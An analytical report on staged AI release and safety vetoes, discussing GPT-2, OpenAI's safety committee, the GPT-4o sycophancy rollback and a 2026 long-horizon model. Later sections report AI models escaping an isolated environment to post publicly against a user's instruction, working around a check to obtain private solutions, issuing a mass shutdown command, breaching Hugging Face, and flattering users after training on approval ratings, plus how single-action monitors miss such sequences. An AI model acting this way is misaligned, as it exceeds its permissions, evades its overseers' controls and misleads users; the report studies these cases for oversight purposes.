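# When staged AI release is genuine safety practice and when it evades a safety veto

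## What are staged release, iterative deployment and a safety veto?

Staged release means making one AI model, or one family of models, available in planned steps, with time between steps to learn and decide whether to continue. A developer might start with a few dozen testers, move on to paying customers and end by letting anyone use the model or even download it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives an early example from 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The usual argument for staged release is that the developer learns something from each step while only a few people are exposed to the model's flaws.

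A model can also reach very wide use through the same steps without anyone ever deciding that it should. Some developers have set up committees to review releases for safety, but a committee can only hold back releases that someone submits to it. So much depends on who decides whether to move from one step to the next, and on what they can refuse.

### Two kinds of learning

A stage is one step of a release, defined by who has access, which version of the model they can use, and which features and safeguards it has. A gate is the decision point between two stages, where someone may allow, delay or refuse the next one. A plan with stages but no gates is only a timetable, because access widens on the set dates whatever happens in the meantime.

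Solaiman describes the time between stages as time for work that reduces risk, such as watching for malicious users and researching possible harms. There is no standard interval, but substantial research into how a system affects people generally takes at least several weeks, often months and sometimes years. A developer that leaves three days between stages may catch crashes and obvious abuse, but it will learn little about harms that take longer to appear.

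Iterative deployment differs from staged release, though people often use the terms interchangeably. It means releasing a succession of improving models and using experience with each to make the next one safer. OpenAI (2023) wrote in the first version of its policy on catastrophic risks that its experience with iterative deployment had led to improvements in its safety infrastructure. If people abuse model A in some unexpected way, the developer can write better filters and tests before it releases model B. In a staged release, the developer uses what it learns about model A to decide whether more people should get model A.

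A company can practice staged release or iterative deployment without the other. It could release every new model to the whole public on the first day and still deploy iteratively, provided it learned from each one. It could also stage the release of a single model and never build another. Iterative deployment alone does not protect the people one model harms before the company learns from it, and what the company learns applies to the next model only to the extent that the two are alike. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concedes part of this in a footnote, which says that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may call for significant safeguards before anyone has seen the harm happen.

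Companies do not always distinguish staged release from iterative deployment in their documents. For example, OpenAI lists "iterated deployment to wider user groups" among its safeguards against malicious users. This is staged release as this report uses the term, because it gives more people access to the same model.

### What a developer can stage

A developer has at least five things to vary from one stage to the next:

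- Size. The developer can release a small version of a model before larger and more capable ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
- Audience. Access can go first to selected testers or trusted customers, then to anyone who proves their identity, then to the public.
- Form of access. People may use the model through a website, build it into their own software, or download it and run it themselves.
- Features. Microsoft, in a 2023 update on its AI safety policies for a British government summit, listed among its precautions for the chatbot Bing Chat an incremental release and a cap on the number of exchanges in one session. A developer can relax a cap like that later. It can also add fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further for their own purposes.
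- Autonomy. A model that only answers questions can later get access to the internet, to passwords or to a company's files, and the developer can reduce how often a person must approve what it does.

Solaiman's gradient has six levels and deals mainly with the form of access. The first level is the fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use and which outsiders may not know exists. The second is gradual or staged release. The third is hosted access, where people type into an interface that the developer runs. The fourth is access through the cloud or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model and gives researchers somewhat more to work with. The fifth is the downloadable model, and the sixth is the fully open system, where every component is available, including the training data. As systems become more open, outsiders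 can audit and study them better, but the developer has less control over misuse.

Staged release doesn't fit neatly into this ordering, because it is a way of moving through the other levels over time. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for instance, went from hosted access to an API after seven months. The levels also don't specify who gets access, since a developer can restrict a hosted model, an API or a download to approved people or open it to everyone.

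Some deployment happens before any outsider has access. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The separation matters because a body that can stop only public releases cannot stop harm that occurs without one. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under its control had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, the AI platform Hugging Face.

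### Why some stages cannot be undone

Rollback means withdrawing a model or feature and returning to the earlier stage. Whether this is possible depends mostly on who has the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model.

When a developer hosts a model, users send requests and get answers back, but the weights stay on servers the developer controls. The developer can close an account, limit how many requests a user may send, restore the previous version or switch the model off. Switching it off makes the model unavailable but does not remove the text and code it has already produced. Customers who have built a business on the model will also object to losing it.

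Publishing the weights removes that option. Everyone who downloads them has a complete copy, so taking the file off the developer's website affects only people who have not yet downloaded it. Solaiman notes that downloadable models are hard to track for misuse, and that users can more easily weaken or disable controls such as content filters. Restricting downloads to approved people provides an unreliable barrier, because the developer cannot fully monitor whether they share the file.

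In 2022 Stability AI released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began, so anything the company learned after that could no longer inform its decision to publish them. A staged plan therefore has to include security. The gate before publishing the weights should also require a higher standard of evidence than the other gates, because publication can't be reversed.

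### Who can refuse a release

A safety veto is the power of a designated body to stop a release on safety grounds, even if management wants to go ahead. The reviewing body is the committee, board or authority that holds this power. Even an expert group has no veto if it only gives advice, because management can release the model anyway. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a body has a veto or only advises, as two real examples show.

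The first is the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI ran jointly. Microsoft wrote in its 2023 update that the two companies established the board's processes in 2021, well before any regulator required such a review. They agreed on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment" (its later use in products). For each review, teams prepared a file on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. The review also covered work to discover what the model could do. Several models, including GPT-4, went through this process, and Microsoft ran its own further safety review on the finished product.

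Microsoft described the review fairly fully, but didn't mention any power to refuse a release or name anyone who could overrule the board. The board may have had the power to refuse a release in practice. On the public description alone, it counts as a mandatory review, and not every release went through it.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has a better documented mandate, which has grown over time. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. By September it had become an independent oversight committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and Altman was no longer a member. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases, and together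 with the full board it could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

Under the everyday procedure in the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, and can do so without the group's participation. The committee may review decisions and demand information, but the framework gives the power to reverse a decision to the board.

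Six months later the committee's position became much stronger, at least on paper. OpenAI was turning its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI nonprofit. Such a company has a stated public purpose as well as duties to shareholders. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which the state agreed not to object. Under these terms, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend the commercial board's meetings but may not be a member of that board. On safety and security matters, the commercial board must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

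These powers appear to remain in place in late 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *As Anthropic Goes Public* on 19 November that the chief executive or a designate still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and that the committee has explicit authority to halt a release. The researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September and wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry in general, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

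There is also some evidence that the committee uses its authority. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman: the committee had twice formally requested a delay, its requests for more data had delayed other models, and management had not resisted. This is the chair's own account, and it gives no dates or model names. It also describes management agreeing to requests, so it cannot show what would happen if management refused one.

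The memorandum names nobody who could overrule the committee. It requires the nonprofit to give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, which implies that the nonprofit can make such changes, and it does not require the Attorney General's consent. The nonprofit's board could therefore presumably narrow the veto after notifying the state.

It is less clear what triggers the committee's review. The 2024 announcement mentions "major" releases. The memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, which sounds broader than a power to halt. With only a power to halt, the committee can't stop a release it never hears about, whereas a release that needs approval waits until the committee has acted. The contract between the nonprofit and the company ought to settle which applies, but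 OpenAI has not published the relevant wording, as Not For Private Gain points out. The group also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff, so they may depend heavily on what management tells them.

The framework is of limited help here because it predates the restructuring and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it by August. The 2025 text covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. It also covers significant changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as new features or the release of weights, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. The Safety Advisory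 Group decides doubtful cases. These rules determine what goes to the advisory group, which has no veto.

### A launch that never happens

Suppose a company's safety committee has a veto, so no model may "launch" without its consent. In March the company gives a new model to 100 testers and calls this a research preview. In June it extends the preview to 1 million users. In September it adds tools that let the model browse the web, run code and send email, and announces this as a feature update. The committee has not voted on any of these steps, because the company has not called any of them a launch.

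At each gate a product manager sensibly asked how much riskier the step was than what the company already did. The risk a step adds to what is already available is its marginal risk, and the situation before the step is the baseline. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The June step mainly raised the probability. A fault that affects one user in 50,000 has about a 0.2% chance of turning up among 100 testers, but it will affect around 20 people among a million users. The September step raised the severity, because a mistake that used to produce a bad answer could now send an email or delete a file.

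The manager compared each stage with the one before it, so each step looked modest. Nobody estimated the cumulative risk, the total added since February, when no outsider had the model. This is piecemeal evasion, which means dividing a release so that the reviewing body never judges the whole, whether or not anyone intended it. The manager may well have acted in good faith. The testers found problems, engineers fixed them, and the company could still roll back to June because it hosts the model. But the policy does not define "launch", and the product team decides which announcements use the word.

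## What did the staged release of GPT-2 achieve?

The staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers nine months to study how convincing the model's text was, how well software could detect that text and who might abuse the model. It also gave other developers an example to copy. The release is weaker evidence of restraint, because OpenAI alone decided whether each stage went ahead, and none of the findings led the company to stop.

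### Four releases in nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could write a page of coherent prose, usually after a few tries, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the uses that worried OpenAI, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and automated abuse. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset, and released only a version with 124 million parameters.

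In February, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. It did not promise a "staged release", a term it first used in May, when it released a version with 355 million parameters. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of the February position. OpenAI's own final account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), treats February as the first stage of the process.

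OpenAI said it released the 355-million-parameter version in May because it thought the risk of misuse, though higher than for the smallest version, was substantially lower than for the full model, and that many other groups could already train something similar. It had also considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human help this took, and how strong the demand was for harmless uses.

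The 774-million version followed in August. OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the new version could change that plan. Neither did, and the full model came out in November. Other developers had released larger models by then. OpenAI explained that it had kept to its plan so that others would have a test case of a complete staged release.

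Between stages, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the models' text, and a center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the models. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked after further training of the model. OpenAI did its own detection research and watched online forums for signs of abuse.

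### How convincing was the text?

The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, first gave GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. They generated 20 continuations with each of the three larger versions and picked the three or four most readable by hand. Readers considered the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. They considered the two largest versions' stories credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article.

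This is a reasonable test of what a propagandist with an editor could do. Spammers would want to generate text unattended, so Kreps and McCain repeated the study without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each version, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average combined rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the 774-million-parameter version and the full model was not statistically significant.

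OpenAI said that these results made it more inclined to release the full model, because the increase over the 774-million-parameter version seemed low. This is a judgment about marginal risk, with the August release as the baseline. Compared with the version released in May, the increase was 0.84 points rather than 0.19. The automated study did not include the smallest version, so it did not measure the total increase since February.

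The averages also don't reflect some of the difference between the two largest models. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave the full model's stories a perfect score, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. That gap is small and could be due to chance, but someone who can generate hundreds of stories and publish only the best will care more about the quality of the best ones than the average. Kreps and McCain expected that a larger sample would make the difference in averages statistically significant. All the stories started from the same news article, so the study provides little evidence about other subjects.

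*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported that people were largely unable to tell AI-generated news from human writing, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. This result was reassuring and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and the paper came out a year after OpenAI had published the full model.

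### Could software detect it?

In May OpenAI tested a simple detector based on how often words and pairs of words appeared. It identified the smallest version's text with 88% accuracy and the full model's with 74%, where guessing would score 50%. When GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, which makes text more predictable, accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest version and 93% for the full model. By November OpenAI had a stronger detector, adapted from another language model, RoBERTa, that recognized the full model's text about 95% of the time.

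A detector that is 95% accurate can flag more genuine posts than synthetic ones when synthetic posts are rare. Suppose a forum receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are synthetic, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 9,500 synthetic posts, but it will also flag 49,500 genuine ones. At 99.9% accuracy, it will flag 990 genuine posts. In August OpenAI said that a working system would likely need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. In November it said that 95% was not enough without other evidence, such as how quickly an account was posting.

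Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on a larger model's text also worked well on text from smaller models, but that the reverse was not true. Defenses based on what a developer sees after releasing a small model may therefore fail against the next size up. OpenAI avoided this problem because it could test the large model privately while the public had only the small ones. It also published text samples from all four versions in May, so outsiders could start work on detection before they had the larger weights.

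Much of the useful evidence came from private access to the full model. The November credibility scores and the detector with 95% accuracy both depended on that access, and neither required releasing a smaller model to the public. Public use did show that people wanted GPT-2 for harmless purposes such as completing code and correcting grammar. But a developer could have learned much of the rest by delaying public release and giving researchers access.

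### Signs of misuse

The Middlebury team tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They collected white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each set. They gave all four models the same opening phrase, about the greatest danger facing the world, and generated about 50 passages from each. Keyword counts and a program that groups texts by topic separated the passages fairly clearly by ideology. In one lapse, the white supremacist model produced a few lines attacking Christianity before returning to its usual themes.

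Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, missed most of the adapted models' output in a small sample. But it hardly ever flagged human writing, so the Middlebury team argued that even a few flagged posts from one network would be reasonable grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI reported these results in November and released the full model anyway. This may have been the right decision, since extremists could already download the 774-million-parameter version and fine-tune it. But OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings could change its plan, and it never said what kind of finding would be bad enough to change it.

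OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. It found a few explicit plans for misuse, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. People on the forums discussed how they might misuse the model, but they showed little understanding of the technology, and the discussion had declined by the middle of May. OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage of the February announcement.

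This is decent evidence about amateurs but hardly any about governments, because a state agency has no reason to discuss its methods on a public forum. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such groups were the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2, that their actions were notoriously hard to monitor, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering them. Solaiman and colleagues also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. A government with enough computing power does not have to wait for a release. In a later study of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, the research center CSET judged it almost certainly possible for countries such as China and Russia to train such a system themselves.

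### What the delay could not control

OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce its work. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

Two master's students at Brown University published a replication of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 in August. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they built it with no previous experience in language modeling. They reused much of Grover's code and rebuilt the dataset from links on Reddit, and their model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most tests. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at commercial rates. They argued that, since many others could do the same, publishing the model would help people defend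 against it.

By November, anyone could download a model much like the one OpenAI was still withholding. The last stage therefore added little risk, regardless of what OpenAI had learned. This also shows that a developer can lose control over when a capability becomes public if competitors are close behind. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, argues that staged release depends on coordination within the field, and that attempts to restrict how researchers share their work met resistance and made slow progress. The cost of copying a model also falls quickly. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model at around $20.

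Rollback was not possible either, because OpenAI published the weights each time. All it could do at each gate was withhold the next size.

Nobody outside OpenAI had the power to refuse a release. OpenAI consulted security experts, policymakers and other researchers, but it described the release decisions as its own. Its agreement with partners let OpenAI veto their papers on safety grounds, and required them to submit each paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. The published summary of the agreement describes no comparable power for partners over the release of GPT-2.

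So the case cannot show how OpenAI would have behaved if a reviewing body had said no. It is also unclear whether an unfavorable result would have changed OpenAI's mind. In the August post announcing the release of a larger model, OpenAI wrote that research on how convincing the text was had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

### What the critics said in 2019

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction among academics who worked on language, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. The technology site The Next Web noted that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, and suggested that an accurate headline would have said only that the company had improved a text generator. The accusation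 was still being made in 2026, when Thickstun, in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, cited GPT-2 as an early case of a company advertising its technology by calling it dangerous.

The digital rights group EFF made a narrower complaint. It took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. This criticism was fair in February, when OpenAI had published samples of text and a list of worries, but weaker by November, after the Cornell and Middlebury studies. OpenAI may have enjoyed the attention, but those studies are also some evidence against the charge that the staged release was a stunt, since the company already had its headlines and didn't need months of negotiation with universities to get them.

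Other critics thought the delay harmed research. The online magazine *The Gradient* published an open letter, *OpenAI*, asking the company to release the model. It then published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which challenged the assumption that access to AI is always good. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output.

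OpenAI's later results partly answer Cohen's objection. A detector built on RoBERTa, which does not generate text, consistently outperformed one built on a GPT-2 model of the same capacity. Researchers needed samples of GPT-2's writing to train such a detector, and OpenAI had published roughly 250,000 for each model and setting. But they did need the weights to study fine-tuned versions, as Middlebury had done. Secrecy also made OpenAI's work harder to check. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to ask GPT-2's creators about details of their evaluation, without success.

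Some researchers valued the staged release mainly as a precedent. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but would make others consider staged release. There is some evidence that it did. The Allen Institute released Grover in stages, and Hugging Face, then a language-technology company, held back some of its own models. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said that the field would need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research before it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that OpenAI was creating one such example.

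### The dispute of 2025

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, gives a different account of GPT-2. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. If that were true, developers could only practice for the moment by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now expected continuous progress, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and gave this as its reason for iterative deployment. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage with "disproportionate" in place of "outsized", so OpenAI seems to have softened the wording.

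Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had helped plan the GPT-2 release and objected publicly (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, so the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He also said that none of the caution had rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

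The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage, though he was defending his own work. OpenAI said it staged the release because of the risks of spam, fake news and impersonation, and these concerns do not depend on any theory of how AGI will arrive. It released larger versions after studying smaller ones, as proponents of the continuous view recommend. OpenAI's account also has some support, because Clark described GPT-2 as practice for more powerful systems. But a company can sensibly practice for such systems whether it expects them to arrive suddenly or gradually.

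Brundage was more worried about what the new account would justify. He thought it set up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns are treated as alarmists, and a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

The harmless outcome of GPT-2 does not show whether delaying its full release was wise. Suppose a developer delays ten models, each with a 10% chance of enabling serious abuse. On average, nine of the delays will prove unnecessary, and people can mock each of them afterwards. Whether the policy was wise depends on how the harm prevented by the tenth delay compares with the downsides of all ten. thezvi makes a similar point about hindsight, and adds that iterative deployment works only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop.

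OpenAI began to shift the burden of proof during the GPT-2 release. In February it withheld the full model although it had no evidence that people would abuse it. By August it planned to release the model unless evidence of harm appeared, although it knew that its monitoring would probably miss the most capable abusers. Six months of study and a growing number of replicas made that change defensible for GPT-2. They would not justify applying the August standard from the start to a more dangerous model that nobody else could yet build.

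## What can real use reveal that testing before release cannot?

Real use can reveal what people want from a model and how the model behaves on tasks longer and messier than those it was tested on. It is a poor way to find harms that are rare, slow or deliberately hidden. It also makes a release safer only if the developer acts on what it learns. The GPT-2 release is weak evidence on these points because researchers with private access produced most of the useful findings, and OpenAI's experience with later models is more informative.

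### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) describes what the company learned after it began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3 through an API in June 2020. OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, and for malware written with its programming model, Codex. It later stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for much more varied purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

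One of OpenAI's safeguards also turned out to target the wrong problem. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study of longer text showed that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk. Laboratory tests alone probably could not have settled this, because the answer depended on what customers would do with longer text.

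The existing academic tests didn't fit the problems OpenAI was seeing. Some covered only one narrow issue, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions, although customers wanted GPT-3 to write. OpenAI built its own measures, along with programs to detect content such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm. It then used both to improve its models' training data, which is how iterative deployment is supposed to work.

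This evidence is biased, though, because OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected. Careful propagandists are harder to notice than spammers, who send a lot of messages. OpenAI may have seen less disinformation than expected because there was less of it, or because its makers hid it better. OpenAI acknowledged the problem by asking what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect. It also admitted that its internal studies of the models' social impact had often raised more questions than they answered.

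OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in stages, starting with a private trial. It ended the waiting list once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, but it did not say how confident it needed to be.

In its 2025 statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI also argued that the public has met a series of slightly better models and has had some chance to adapt to each. A school that sees essays written by a weak model can change its exams before a stronger model arrives. Secret testing can't provide this benefit, however thorough it is. But schools, courts and employers need enough time between releases to make changes, and OpenAI did not say how much.

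OpenAI's argument for learning from use still allowed for restricting release. The company wrote that lessons from earlier models, or from different training methods, are useful but not definitive for future systems. If a future model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might limit access to trusted users or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

### The long-running model of 2026

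*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI on July 20, 2026, gives the best recent example. It describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it.

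OpenAI described two incidents. In one, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to submit work on a public website, and the model did that instead, after spending an hour finding a weakness in the isolated environment meant to prevent it. In the other incident, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, and the model worked around the check and said so in its comments to the user.

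OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior. They were designed for models that work for shorter periods, and many of the company's controls looked at one action at a time. Over a long task, each action can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to do this better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it and alert the user. Then it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of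 the safeguards.

This is close to what a staged release should look like. Few people had access, and the company was watching. When it found a problem, it stopped, then returned to limited access instead of expanding.

It is less clear how much real use contributed to these findings. According to OpenAI, the contest entry happened during an internal evaluation, and the private solutions were stored on an evaluation system. Both incidents therefore seem to have occurred during tests of the model's abilities, and a longer, more realistic safety test might have exposed the same behavior. OpenAI can fairly claim that it learned which tests were missing by closely observing a model doing long tasks, but the case does not show that it could have learned this only through deployment.

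OpenAI is also the only source for this account, and it judged its own success. It gave no figures for users, sessions or incidents, and did not say what share of the bad actions the new safeguards caught. The replays tested those safeguards against the incidents that had inspired them, which is easier than catching a new kind of failure. "Low severity" also seems generous for at least one of the missed actions. The model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on one machine, and it failed only because it timed out. OpenAI named no reviewing body that had approved either the first use or the return, although internal use is also a stage of release.

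Limited access also doesn't guarantee limited effects. OpenAI quickly closed the public contest entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. That caused no harm, but the day after OpenAI published its July 20 report, it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test of pre-release models' hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The report doesn't mention the breach or link the long-running model to it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), the breach caught OpenAI officials unaware, and in August the company slowed model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI was evidently monitoring some of its internal activity much better than the rest.

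### A warning that did not stop a launch

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, despite signs of trouble beforehand. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

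OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through. The model generally did well on automated tests. In an A/B test comparing it with the old version, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before launch. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company gave the good test results more weight than a few experts' impressions and launched the model.

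The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. Late that night it reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It later said launching the update had been "the wrong call".

Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that, within days, wide use exposed a fault that the tests and the small trial had missed, and that OpenAI could withdraw the update because it hosted the model. But people whose job was to look for problems had given OpenAI a useful warning before the launch, and the results of the small trial had wrongly favored release.

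The small trial failed because it measured user approval. OpenAI's A/B tests tracked things like thumbs-up ratings and which of two answers users preferred, and one change in the update was to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings during training. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such measures, and adding more users to the trial would only have made the misleading result more precise.

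OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately before combining them. Each looked beneficial, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an opt-in early trial. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when the only evidence was an indirect measure or an expert's judgment and the A/B results looked good. That last commitment matters most, because in April OpenAI mainly failed to act on a signal it already had. The other measures would produce more signals, but management could still overrule them.

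The company reacted very differently to the long-running model in 2026. It may have learned from GPT-4o, but the decision was probably also easier. Pausing an internal model slows some employees' work, whereas holding back the GPT-4o update would have meant withholding a product that users in the trial appeared to like.

### What a clean trial can prove

Suppose a small trial measures the right thing and nothing goes wrong. This still proves less than one might expect. Let p be the probability that a session ends in a serious failure. If the sessions are independent, the probability that all n of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, set this equal to 0.05:

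(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, a trial of n sessions would have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures.

After 10,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If 100 million sessions follow, the trial can't rule out 30,000 failures, though the real number could be zero. The developer would need 10 million clean sessions to lower that figure to 30.

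Expanding in several steps helps with this. If each stage has ten times as many sessions as the one before, and a stage of n sessions produces no failures, the upper bound on the expected number of failures in the next stage is 10n × 3/n, or about 30, however large the stages become. If a developer instead jumps from 10,000 sessions to 100 million, the bound rises to about 30,000. This is a good reason to prefer a series of stages to one small pilot followed by a general release, though it doesn't account for the delay each stage adds, which economists have tried to model. Whether 30 failures are tolerable depends on the failure. Thirty flattering answers hardly matter, but 30 break-ins at other companies would be serious, and even one failure that could kill thousands of people is too many.

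The calculation also makes generous assumptions. Ten engineers running 1,000 sessions each will probably try similar things, so their trial provides much less information than 10,000 independent sessions would. The public may use the model differently from the testers. And the 3/n bound applies only to failures the developer notices. If its monitoring catches only one failure in ten, the bound on all failures is 30/n, so 10,000 apparently clean sessions are compatible with 300,000 failures in 100 million sessions.

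### Harms that a bigger trial would still miss

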